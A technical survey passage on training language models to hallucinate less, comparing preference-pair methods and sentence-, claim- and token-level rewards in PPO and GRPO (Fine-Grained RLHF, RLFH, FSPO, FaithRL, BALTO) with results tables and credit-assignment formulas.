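Lim and colleagues have the model correct its own answers. Automatic checkers identify the wrong objects, attributes and relations, and the model rewrites the answer to fix them and add missing details. They compared the average log-probability of 200 corrected answers with that of the originals. GPT-4V's corrections were much less probable, while the model's own were about as probable. On AMBER, the 7B model had a lower hallucination rate than SENTINEL (12.6% against 14.6%), but the 13B model had a higher one (17.6% against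 13.2%). Coverage fell by about ten points for both sizes, even though the rewriting step was supposed to restore detail.

The rejected text can be off-policy too. Some methods insert errors into a correct answer, which takes little effort but may teach the model to avoid mistakes it does not make. POVID, one such method, changed the hallucination rate on AMBER by a point or less in tests by Yang and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues, although Peng and colleagues list a drop of nearly seven points. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) explains that a model's own errors can survive training on other models' answers because the invented words may remain its most probable choice.

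Edits can also leave traces of style. If GPT-4 writes all the chosen sentences and the policy writes all the rejected ones, DPO can widen the gap between them by teaching the model to sound like GPT-4. HA-DPO avoids this by having GPT-4 reword both sides, but then both are off-policy. When Peng and colleagues did the same with their own pairs, hallucinations rose only slightly, as the table above shows, but the score on MM-Vet, a general test of visual conversation, fell from 32.6 to 31.3, losing nearly all of the gain from training. They did not test rewording only one side, which would show how much the model learns from style.

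### Why images may be easier than facts

A preference pair that differs only in "two dogs" versus "three dogs" can train an image-language model to use the picture more accurately, because the evidence is in its input. A model writing about Marie Curie from memory has only its weights to draw on. If it has seen both 1911 and 1921 in connection with her prize and gives them similar probabilities, a correction can make the right year more likely. If it has never learned where a minor footballer was born, the correction can at best teach it that one birthplace, and at worst trains it to state details it has not learned.

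The pilot experiment for FLAME suggests this risk is real, because training on biographies written with retrieved documents made the model less factual. Fine-tuning on corrections first, as OPA-DPO does, could make the problem worse for facts, since it makes unfamiliar statements more probable without checking whether the model knows them.

Sampling alternative sentences gives some protection against rewarding lucky guesses, because a pair exists only if the model produces both a true and a false version. If a sampled sentence is true with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include both is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. With five samples, this is 94% for $p = 0.5$ but only 10% for $p = 0.02$. Most pairs would therefore be about facts the model sometimes gets right, though a few would still reward lucky guesses.

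### Preferences over single facts

Yuan and colleagues select such facts deliberately. They suspected that whole-paragraph labels were the reason why their biography-trained models had changed so few word choices on other topics. Their method, APEFT, adds pairs that each concern one fact:

1. ChatGPT splits the answers in existing preference pairs into single facts.
2. The model judges several times whether each fact is true or false.
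3. The method keeps only facts that the model judges correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others.
4. A correct judgement becomes the chosen response and a wrong one the rejected response.

For the Curie biography, the prompt might ask whether she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921, with "false" as the chosen response and "true" as the rejected one. Both responses are probable under the model and have the same style, which avoids the two main weaknesses of corrections. But the model practises judging sentences rather than writing them, and whether this improves its writing has to be tested.

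The researchers added 2,063 of these pairs to about 2,700 ordinary pairs of biographies. With DPO, the results were as follows:

| Model and training | Biographies | Other long answers | Questions with a false premise | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Biography pairs | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| Biography and single-fact pairs | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |
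| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Biography pairs | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| Biography and single-fact pairs | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |

(The first two columns are FActScores and the last two are percentages of correct answers.)

The single-fact pairs helped Llama-2 slightly on everything. On Llama-3, they helped with the questions but made long answers less accurate. The four other preference methods that Yuan and colleagues tried on Llama-3 showed the same pattern. Accuracy on biographies fell with three of them, and accuracy on other long answers fell with all four. The reported gain of 3.45% is an average that includes the loss on long answers, which the method was meant to improve.

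The largest gains were on questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics. Spotting a false premise is close to the true-or-false task in the training pairs, so the model may have learned the task more than the facts. Consistent with this, a control experiment replaced the selected facts with trivia questions about famous people in the training data, pairing right answers with wrong ones. With DPO on Llama-3, the trivia pairs did slightly better than the selected facts on short questions (77.9%) and on other long answers (71.7), but far worse on false premises (50.2%).

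### Sentence and claim pairs in text-only work

Text-only methods that pair single sentences for factuality still seem rare. *LongDPO* (2025) is similar, but it pairs segments. It generates a long text one segment at a time, sampling several candidates for each segment and storing checked facts from the text so far. It chooses the candidate with the highest quality score that doesn't conflict with the stored facts, and rejects another candidate at random. The rejected segment can be entirely true but less well written, so most of the training signal is about quality.

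Other recent methods check facts but still train on whole answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each answer factual or hallucinated, and reverses the preference if people preferred a hallucinated answer to a factual one. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) scores answers by the consistency of their individual facts, then pairs the best with the worst. It scored higher than FactAlign in three of four comparisons (for example, 58.0 against 57.1 on biographies by Llama-3-8B) and 1.2 points lower in the fourth. Its largest gains over FactAlign were with Phi-3-mini, where its answers also contained about a third fewer claims.

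The cleanest minimal pairs in text come from *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to verify answers rather than write them. The model searches the web and judges the claims in an answer. *EAVer* took 794 of the model's records that contained wrong verdicts and corrected only those verdicts, leaving every search, quotation and note unchanged. A mask then restricts DPO to the verdict words. The model readily writes both "supported" and "unsupported", so a correction is neither improbable nor recognisable by its style.

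Two of their precautions would also make sense for factual writing. They used only cases where the model had already found enough evidence for the right verdict. For a biography, this would mean correcting a claim only where the model knows the fact. They also changed "supported" to "unsupported" in 405 pairs and did the reverse in 389, so that the model could not succeed by rejecting everything. Corrections to a biography usually remove or soften a false detail, so pairs in which a true, specific sentence is preferred to a vague one would balance them.

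## Rewarding each sentence or claim in PPO

PPO does not need preference pairs and can reward each sentence or claim in a new answer separately. The value model can also lower a sentence's credit for later errors that the sentence leads to. The main experiments with sentence rewards in PPO date from 2023 and 2024 and used small models. When researchers gave the same rewards either piece by piece or all at the end, the piece-by-piece version usually scored higher, by about one to four points on average.

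### How a later error counts against an earlier sentence

The reward for a sentence goes to its last token. Let $r_t$ be the reward of token $t$, and let $V_t$ be the value model's prediction, just before that token, of all the reward still to come. PPO then applies generalized advantage estimation, again without the discount factor:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

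The term $\delta_t$ is positive if a token turned out better than the value model predicted. The example below uses invented values to show how this spreads credit. It treats each sentence as one step, with a reward of +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false.

| Sentence | Reward | Value before | Value after | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She discovered uranium." | −1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
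| "She named it after the planet Uranus." | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| "Several of her students also became well-known chemists." | +1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The first two sentences are consecutive and have the same reward, but the first gets nearly all the negative credit because it made the second likely. The third sentence, from a different answer, is true, but its $\delta$ is negative because the value model predicts that invented names will follow. Credit based only on each sentence's own reward would be −1, −1 and +1.

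With $\lambda = 0.95$, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6% in a token's advantage, so distant rewards affect that advantage almost entirely through the value function $V$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the weight is 37%.

If the value model were perfect, it wouldn't matter where the rewards were. Even if all the sentence rewards arrived at the end, the value would fall as soon as the model wrote "uranium", and every advantage would be the same. But the value model would then have to recognise the false sentence by itself, which amounts to checking facts. With sentence rewards, the verifier checks the facts, and the value model only has to predict the rewards still to come.

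This help matters because value models are often poor. *TPPO* (2026) finds that, on reasoning tasks with a single reward at the end, standard PPO value models fail to track how the expected reward changes as the text grows. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the quality of the value model directly determines how efficiently PPO learns.

### Three reward models for three kinds of error

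Fine-Grained RLHF, the method for which Wu and colleagues collected QA-Feedback, is the origin of this approach. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally gives one reward per answer. Wu and colleagues instead trained three reward models on their error labels:

- The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons.
- The factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence, after comparing it with the source passages.
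- The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer.

The reward for token $t$ combines them:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for segment $j$, which ends at token $T_j^k$, and $L_k$ is the number of segments. The last term penalises drift from the initial model $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. A relevant sentence without commas therefore receives 0.8 if it is true and −0.2 if it is false. A false sentence with one comma receives +0.1 if both parts are relevant, because it gets the relevance reward twice.

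Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy, T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers. They compared Fine-Grained RLHF with ordinary RLHF, which used one reward model trained on the same workers' preferences, and with supervised training on all 3,853 human-written answers. The scores below come from the three reward models and are averages over three runs.

| Training | Sentences without a factual error | Sentence parts without a relevance error | Completeness score |
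|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000 answers | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.05 |
| Supervised, 3,853 answers | 75.6% | 50.8% | 0.04 |
| Preference-based RLHF | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.10 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.14 |

Fine-Grained RLHF has an advantage on these graders' scores because it trained on them. But on 200 test questions, the human workers also found fewer factual errors in its answers than in any other model's. They judged its answers more complete than those of preference-based RLHF in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They rated its answers better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference of 61 answers to 49 that could easily be chance.

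The experiment does not isolate the effect of granularity, because several other things changed too. The two methods learned from different labels, and one used three reward models while the other used one. The preference model was also weak, predicting the workers' choices correctly only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, although always answering "no error" would score about 68% if errors were as common as in the training data. The researchers also tuned each method separately and ended up with different values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$.

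### Reward models that compete

The weights had a larger effect on factuality than the switch from preferences to fine-grained rewards. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for factuality and completeness fixed and changed only the one for relevance:

| Relevance weight | Sentences without a factual error | Sentence parts without a relevance error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 63.7% | −0.23 |
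| 0.3 | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 86.0% | 42.5% | 0.24 |

Fine-Grained RLHF was less factual than preference-based RLHF when its relevance reward had a weight of 0.4. Lowering the weight to 0.2 made its answers 46% longer, and they copied more from the passages. Copied text is rarely false, but much of it is off-topic, so the factuality reward encourages copying while the relevance reward discourages it.

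Removing one reward model at a time had similar effects. Without the relevance model, answers grew from an average length of 102 to 179 and copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality model, the share of correct sentences on the development questions fell from 82.5% to 64.0%, well below the 73.5% before reinforcement learning. The answers became direct but disregarded the passages. For example, the model's answer for the cost of raising the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* was about $2 billion, but in the passage that figure covers the whole disaster, including compensation to victims.

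The competition was also visible during training. The relevance reward rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. The factuality reward increased throughout.

### The same rewards at the end of the answer

To isolate the effect of granularity, a researcher would have to add up the sentence rewards and give the total at the last token. Wu and colleagues did not do this for question answering, but their test on toxic language comes close. They rewarded GPT-2 after each sentence according to how much that sentence lowered an automatic toxicity score. These rewards add up to the initial score minus the final one, so their total differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant.

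The average toxicity of the worst of four samples was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward at the end and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell in fewer steps with sentence rewards. However, that run had a weaker penalty for drift ($\beta = 0.1$ instead of 0.3), which may account for part of the difference.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, made the comparison on question answering. Their policy, Llama-2-7B, first learned from ChatGPT's answers to cite retrieved passages. It then trained with PPO on three rewards:

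- one at the end of the answer, for containing the expected information
- one at the end of each sentence, for being supported by the passages it cites
- one at the closing bracket of each citation, for being relevant

A second run received the sum of the same rewards at the last token.

| Test set and measure | Before PPO | Sum at the end | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, expected answers included | 35.6% | 34.3% | 36.0% |
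| ASQA, sentences supported by their citations | 74.8% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| ASQA, relevant citations | 68.0% | 70.1% | 72.4% |
| ELI5, expected claims included | 12.0% | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| ELI5, sentences supported by their citations | 49.7% | 51.8% | 51.3% |
| ELI5, relevant citations | 45.7% | 49.3% | 51.1% |

On a third set, QAMPARI, separate rewards did better than the summed reward on all four measures. Across the ten measures on the three sets, separate rewards improved on the model before PPO by an average of 1.6 points, and the summed reward by 0.5. This is one of the cleanest tests of granularity in PPO, and the effect is small.

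On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model had not trained on, separate rewards raised the share of sentences with supporting citations from 53.6% to 56.2%. Factual accuracy, measured by FActScore, barely changed, at 83.8% with the sum and 83.9% with separate rewards.

Huang and colleagues found a bigger difference with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own best answers. Choosing the best continuations after every sentence, instead of the best of 16 complete answers, raised citation support on ELI5 from 54.1% to 58.8%. But this method uses the sentence scores to search for a better answer, and fine-tuning then raises the probability of every sentence in that answer.

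### Finer verdicts or finer reward models

Fine-grained training involves two choices. Developers decide how finely to judge the training answers, and how finely the reward model scores new ones. Cai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FoRAG*, varied these separately for a Llama-2-7B model that answers questions from web pages. They used verdicts on whole answers, on sentences or on claims, and a reward model that scores either a whole segment or every token in it. (They then combine the token scores into one score per segment.) This gives six combinations. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged consistent with the web pages:

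| Verdicts used for training | Chinese, segment scores | Chinese, token scores | English, segment scores | English, token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 75.6% | 72.4% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Sentences | 80.7% | 78.1% | 87.9% | 86.0% |
| Claims | 82.2% | 78.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% |

Before this training, the shares were 65.8% in Chinese and 79.8% in English. With segment scores, verdicts on whole answers therefore accounted for nearly 60% of the total gain in each language. Sentence verdicts added about 30% of the gain, and claim verdicts about 10%. Token scores did worse in every comparison, and Cai and colleagues suspect that the token-level reward models overfitted.

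The last step is smaller partly because claim verdicts make each sentence's reward more accurate but do not change where it goes. Cai and colleagues combine the verdicts on a sentence's claims into one score and give it at the end of the sentence. Claim verdicts added six correct answers out of 398 in Chinese and three out of 272 in English.

Scoring sentences instead of whole answers gives the reward model many more labels to learn from and gives PPO its scores earlier. FoRAG can't separate the effects of these two changes, because no run trains the reward model on sentence verdicts and then gives PPO the sum of the sentence scores at the end of the answer. The grading is also noisy. When people judged 200 of the Chinese answers twice, the two rounds agreed on whether an answer was consistent in only 69.5% of cases.

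Training took 52% longer with sentence rewards than with whole-answer rewards, and 68% longer with claim verdicts. Much of this extra time is avoidable, because the program ran the reward model separately for each sentence. Wu and colleagues measured an increase of only about 1% with reward models that score all the segments of an answer in one pass.

### A policy that judges its own claims

RLFH (reinforcement learning for hallucination), the method by Wen and colleagues, has no trained reward model, because the policy checks its own claims. It rates how informative each one is on a scale from 1 to 5. Each claim then earns a truth reward at its last word, and each sentence earns an informativeness reward:

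$$r_{\text{truth}} = f\,|g|, \qquad r_{\text{info}} = 1.2\, \log\Big(1 + \max\big(-0.9,\; \textstyle\sum_i g_i\big)\Big).$$

The number $f$ depends on the verdict, $g$ depends on the rating, and the sum covers all the claims in the sentence. For Qwen2.5-7B, $f$ is 0.45 for a correct claim, −1.0 for one that the evidence does not settle and −1.7 for a wrong one. Hedging reduces the penalty for a wrong claim to 1.5 and the reward for a correct one to 0.35. The value of $g$ is 1.25 for the top informativeness rating and −0.2 for the lowest, so an uninformative sentence loses reward even if it is true.

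These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it makes a claim. With natural logarithms, a sentence with one claim of the top rating gets a reward of 1.54 if the claim is correct and −1.15 if it is wrong, so the expected reward is positive when the claim has a better than 43% chance of being correct. Because the logarithm flattens, a second claim of the same rating in that sentence needs a 59% chance. Without the informativeness reward, the threshold would be 79% for every claim, and the model would probably say much less.

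Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on HotpotQA, biographies and SQuADv2 questions. They then repeated the training with the rewards combined into one value per sentence or per answer. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, did the grading. The first column is the average FActScore across the three test sets, and each pair of numbers gives the correct and incorrect claims per answer.

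| Model and reward | Average FActScore | HotpotQA claims | Biography claims | Biographies answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 63.9 | 4.6 / 2.4 | 17.6 / 12.5 | 84% |
| One reward per answer | 64.7 | 3.6 / 1.4 | 15.9 / 9.3 | 88% |
| One per sentence | 66.9 | 5.3 / 2.2 | 17.1 / 10.8 | 92% |
| One per claim | 68.6 | 6.2 / 2.1 | 17.3 / 11.0 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 63.8 | 9.1 / 4.8 | 20.9 / 23.1 | 73% |
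| One reward per answer | 65.1 | 8.1 / 4.3 | 20.2 / 20.0 | 65% |
| One per sentence | 65.5 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 19.7 / 18.4 | 64% |
| One per claim | 66.8 | 7.3 / 3.7 | 17.5 / 15.5 | 59% |

Claim rewards look useful for Llama. On HotpotQA, training with one reward per answer reduced the number of both correct and incorrect claims. With claim rewards, the model made more correct claims than before training and slightly fewer incorrect ones.

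Qwen's results are harder to interpret because each step towards finer rewards raised its FActScore but also reduced the number of correct claims and the share of people it wrote about. FActScore ignores declined prompts, so Qwen's average would rise if most of the prompts it declined were about obscure people, even if the biographies it still wrote had not improved.

This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of granularity in factual writing, since every run uses the same verdicts and starting policy. But it may be unfair to the answer-level reward. Wen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$ throughout, whereas Wu and colleagues tuned it and chose 0.99 for a single final reward on both of their tasks. With 0.95, a final reward affects training on the early sentences of a long biography almost only through the value model. Wen and colleagues also do not say whether the single reward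 is the sum or the average of the finer ones, which would change its size relative to the penalty for drift.

Accuracy was similar whether the judge was the policy being trained or a frozen copy of the original model. For Qwen, the average score was 66.8 with either judge. For Llama, it was 68.6 with the policy and 67.5 with the frozen copy. The choice of judge can greatly affect length, though. When Qwen judged Llama's answers, the trained Llama model gave only 6.8 correct claims per biography.

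### The move away from value models

Researchers have since largely replaced this kind of training with methods that have no value model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) explains that accurate value models for large language models are difficult to train and take a lot of compute, so developers turned to simpler alternatives. Wen and colleagues themselves suggest GRPO as a way to run RLFH with less compute. In factuality training, the successors include BALTO and FSPO. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) introduces FSPO, which scores each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence.

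Rewards designed for PPO do not transfer directly to methods without a value model, such as GRPO. When PPO's value model fully predicts the reward for a true sentence, the sentence's advantage is close to zero. Without a value model, a fixed bonus for true statements keeps raising the probability even of statements the model would have written anyway. Li and colleagues tested fixed bonuses like those in RLFH inside their GRPO-based method, and on financial questions at most 49.6% of answers were free of hallucinations, compared with 92.5% for BALTO. This is a good reason not to copy RLFH's rewards into GRPO, but it is weak evidence of how well they work in PPO, which subtracts the expected reward.

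Some researchers are trying to fix value models instead. *Bringing Value Models Back* replaces the usual value model with a stronger, generative one, so that training can again give different credit to different parts of an answer.

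## Sentence and token advantages in group-based reinforcement learning

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it does not distinguish good parts from bad ones. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that if an answer succeeds because of one good step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the preamble and filler as much as that step.

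A verifier can supply the missing distinction. FSPO uses the verifier's verdicts to change the sign of the answer's advantage, and *Think Through Uncertainty* applies the advantage only to the words of claims. BALTO ignores the answer's score and gives each token its own advantage. It has the best results so far, and its experiments also suggest that some other rules work badly because they give true statements too much credit.

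### Flipping the sign: FSPO

FSPO trains models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), the preprint of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, found that such models often hallucinate more than ordinary ones. On HaluEval, where a model judges which of two answers is right, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8%. Li and Ng examined 200 of R1's mistakes and traced most of them to incorrect reasoning steps, which a reward for the final answer alone does not penalise.

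In FSPO, a verifier compares each reasoning sentence $j$ with source passages. The verdict $v_j$ is 1 if the passages support the sentence, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for answer $i$ adds the average verdict to its correctness $c_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$R_i = c_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j.$$

GRPO turns this into an advantage $A_i$ for the whole answer. FSPO then reverses its sign on every sentence whose verdict disagrees with it, so that the tokens of sentence $j$ get

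$$\hat{A}_{i,j} = \begin{cases} v_j\,|A_i| & \text{if } v_j = 1 \text{ or } v_j = -1 \\ A_i & \text{if } v_j = 0. \end{cases}$$

In the group of four Curie biographies from the first section, the better biography had an advantage of +1.41 and the worse one −1.41. FSPO would give +1.41 to every true sentence in these two biographies and −1.41 to every false one, so training would no longer make false sentences more likely or true ones less likely.

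The size of a sentence's advantage still depends on the whole answer. The other two biographies in that group were half true, which was exactly the group average, so their advantage was 0 and flipping doesn't change it. FSPO therefore doesn't penalize the two false sentences in each. The same false sentence would get a large penalty in an unusually good or unusually bad biography.

Flipping also means that advantages no longer have to average zero over the answers in a group, as they do in GRPO. If the passages support 90% of an answer's sentences and contradict the rest, and the sentences are equally long, the answer's average advantage under FSPO is $0.8\,|A_i|$, which is positive even when $A_i$ is negative.

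Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 maths problems:

| Model | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.2 → 58.4 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7 → 67.1 | 26.4 → 41.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

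(All figures are percentages, before and after training. The first three tests measure truthfulness and the last one mathematics.)

These gains include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved on the same data. Li and Ng also compared FSPO with plain GRPO and with GRPO with the average verdict in its reward but no flipping. FSPO did better than both, but Li and Ng show this only in training curves for one model.

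Li and colleagues had less success with FSPO when they tested a version of it as a baseline for BALTO, alongside a version of GRPO with the same verifier and reward (the share of correct claims). The two assigned credit in the same way except for flipping. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, flipping lowered the share of answers without a hallucination in six and made answers more informative in seven. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-8B on financial questions, the share without a hallucination fell from 91.7% to 59.4%. This is roughly what one would expect from a rule that rewards true claims in both good and bad answers.

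*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested FSPO on questions that require facts from several documents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 66.0% correct and 18.3% hallucinated answers after FSPO, compared with 82.8% and 14.4% after plain GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FSPO produced fewer hallucinations than GRPO but also fewer correct answers. Researchers with a rival method ran all of these tests, and they may have spent less effort tuning FSPO than their own method.

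### Changing the size instead of the sign

Gui and colleagues' own method multiplies the answer's advantage by a weight for each reasoning step, without changing the advantage's sign. The weight is 1 if the verdict on the step matches the sign, and $\alpha$ if it does not. They got the best results with $\alpha = 0$, which leaves out the unsupported steps of good answers and the supported steps of bad ones. Mask-DPO does the same with the sentences of a preference pair.

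They combined these weights with a new reward for the final answer. If the untrained model answers a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and hallucinates on a share $y_0$, the reward is $y_0$ for a correct answer, $-x_0$ for a hallucinated one, and 0 for an unnecessary refusal. On one of the test sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 59.2% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 16.3% before training. At those rates, answering has a positive expected reward only if the model's chance of being right is above 78%.

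| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with step weights | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| GRPO with the new reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The new reward prevented more hallucinations than the step weights did. On their own, the weights also reduced correct answers by five points, but adding them to the new reward improved both measures. The weights most clearly affected the reasoning itself. With both parts, the share of reasoning steps supported by the evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while plain GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. The method needs questions whose required evidence is known, so it can't be used for most requests for long factual answers.

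A second method called FaithRL, from *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026), gets finer credit partly by sampling. It cuts the model's reasoning just before the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there. Both the original and the new version enter the group. If the original earns $R$ and the new version earns $R'$, the shared beginning gets credit for their average, and the difference is attributed entirely to the two continuations. SENTINEL's pairs of alternative next sentences also contrast continuations of the same text.

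Nie and colleagues also reward sentences directly. If the final answer is correct, each supported reasoning sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one −1, with deductions for repetition and for true sentences that add nothing. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1, including the true ones.

Resampling seems to matter more than the sentence rewards. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the full method raised the share of answers that agree with the source from 66.2% to 79.8%. Without resampling, the share was only 67.2%, although the answers still matched the correct ones better than before training. Nie and colleagues did not test resampling without the sentence rewards.

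### Rewarding only the words of claims

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) keeps a single advantage for the whole answer but controls which tokens receive it. Its model, CURE, first reasons about a question and lists the claims it could make, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. It then writes its answer from the claims with a confidence of at least 0.8.

This only works if the confidence scores are informative, and rewarding factuality can make them less so. When Liu and Wang trained for correct claims and accurate confidence at the same time, about 95% of the scores were above 0.9 by the end. Correct claims had become so common during training that high confidence was nearly always the best choice.

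They therefore train the two separately. DPO first teaches the model accurate confidence, using pairs in which the claims are identical and only the confidence statements differ. GRPO then improves the claims with the reward

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{T} (z_k - \epsilon) = S - \epsilon\,T, \qquad \epsilon = 0.6,$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if not, $T$ is the number of claims and $S$ the number of correct ones. An answer that is malformed, off-topic or impossible to check gets −1 instead. During this stage a mask gives the advantage only to the tokens that state claims. The confidence figures and the reasoning about confidence get none.

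With a penalty of $\epsilon = 0.6$ per claim, a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. If $\epsilon$ were 0, wrong claims would not lower the reward, and if it were 1, even correct ones would not raise it. Liu and Wang tried six values and found that 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

But the mask does not separate true claims from false ones. An answer with eight correct claims out of ten gets a reward of 2, and so does an answer with five out of five. If the group's average reward is 1, GRPO makes all ten claims in the first answer more likely, including the two false ones.

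The table shows the share of claims that VeriScore's checker accepted after each stage of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| After | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on format and relevance | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| Training on confidence (DPO) | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| Training on factuality (GRPO with the mask) | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the confidence stage. Its training pairs don't favour one claim over another, so the model probably became more accurate mainly by leaving out claims it doubted. The masked stage added 0.4 to 1.9 points.

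Liu and Wang did not run the masked stage without the mask, so the mask's contribution is unknown. After that stage, the confidence figures separated correct claims from incorrect ones about as well as before. The chance that a correct claim has a higher confidence than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing, rose from 0.648 to 0.667 on FactBench and fell from 0.688 to 0.676 on biographies. A mask cannot fully prevent training from changing the confidence figures, because the same weights produce both the figures and the claims.

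### Balancing the credit inside each answer: BALTO

BALTO drops the answer's score altogether and uses only its verifier's labels on tokens. With $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer has 3 wrong tokens and 60 tokens in supported claims. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1, for a total of −3. Each supported token gets 3/60, or 0.05, for a total of +3, so the advantages sum to zero.

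This balance removes the incentive to pad answers with true statements. If the answer had 120 supported tokens instead of 60, each would get 0.025 and the total would still be 3. An answer without errors gets no credit. If an answer has errors but no supported claims, BALTO applies only the penalties.

For the same answer, FSPO would assign 60 positive advantages and 3 negative ones of equal size, so the positive total would be 20 times the negative total in size.

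BALTO samples eight answers to each prompt and uses GRPO's clipped objective, but it never compares the answers with each other. Suppose one answer gives a wrong revenue figure and another gives the right figure and contains no errors. BALTO makes the wrong figure less likely, but it gives the positive credit to other true statements in the first answer. The model learns nothing from the second answer, which GRPO would have made more likely.

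The advantages sum to zero, but the resulting changes in probability need not. If the model was already almost certain to write a supported token, that token's gradient is close to zero, so its share of the positive credit has little effect.

### The variance theorem

Li and colleagues prove that BALTO's updates are less noisy than GRPO's under certain conditions. The theorem compares answers of a fixed length $T$, with a GRPO reward that records only whether an answer contains a hallucination. It makes two assumptions about the gradients of the tokens once the reward and the token labels are known:

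- every token's gradient has the same covariance matrix, and the covariance between two tokens' gradients is that matrix times a correlation
- these correlations average zero or more over all pairs of tokens

If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one token's gradient, the variances of the two summed gradients satisfy

$$V_{\text{GRPO}} \ge T\,\sigma^2, \qquad V_{\text{BALTO}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]\,\sigma^2.$$

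The absolute values of the advantages sum to $2N^-$, and the variance is at most $\sigma^2$ times the square of that sum, which gives the factor of 4. BALTO therefore has the lower variance whenever $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$. If every answer has 3 wrong tokens, the left side is 36, so any length above 36 tokens is enough.

The condition is harder to meet in long answers because the left side grows with the square of the number of errors. At the 2.77% error rate from the pilot study, the condition fails for answers longer than about 326 tokens, even if every answer has exactly that rate. BALTO may still have the lower variance for these longer answers, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

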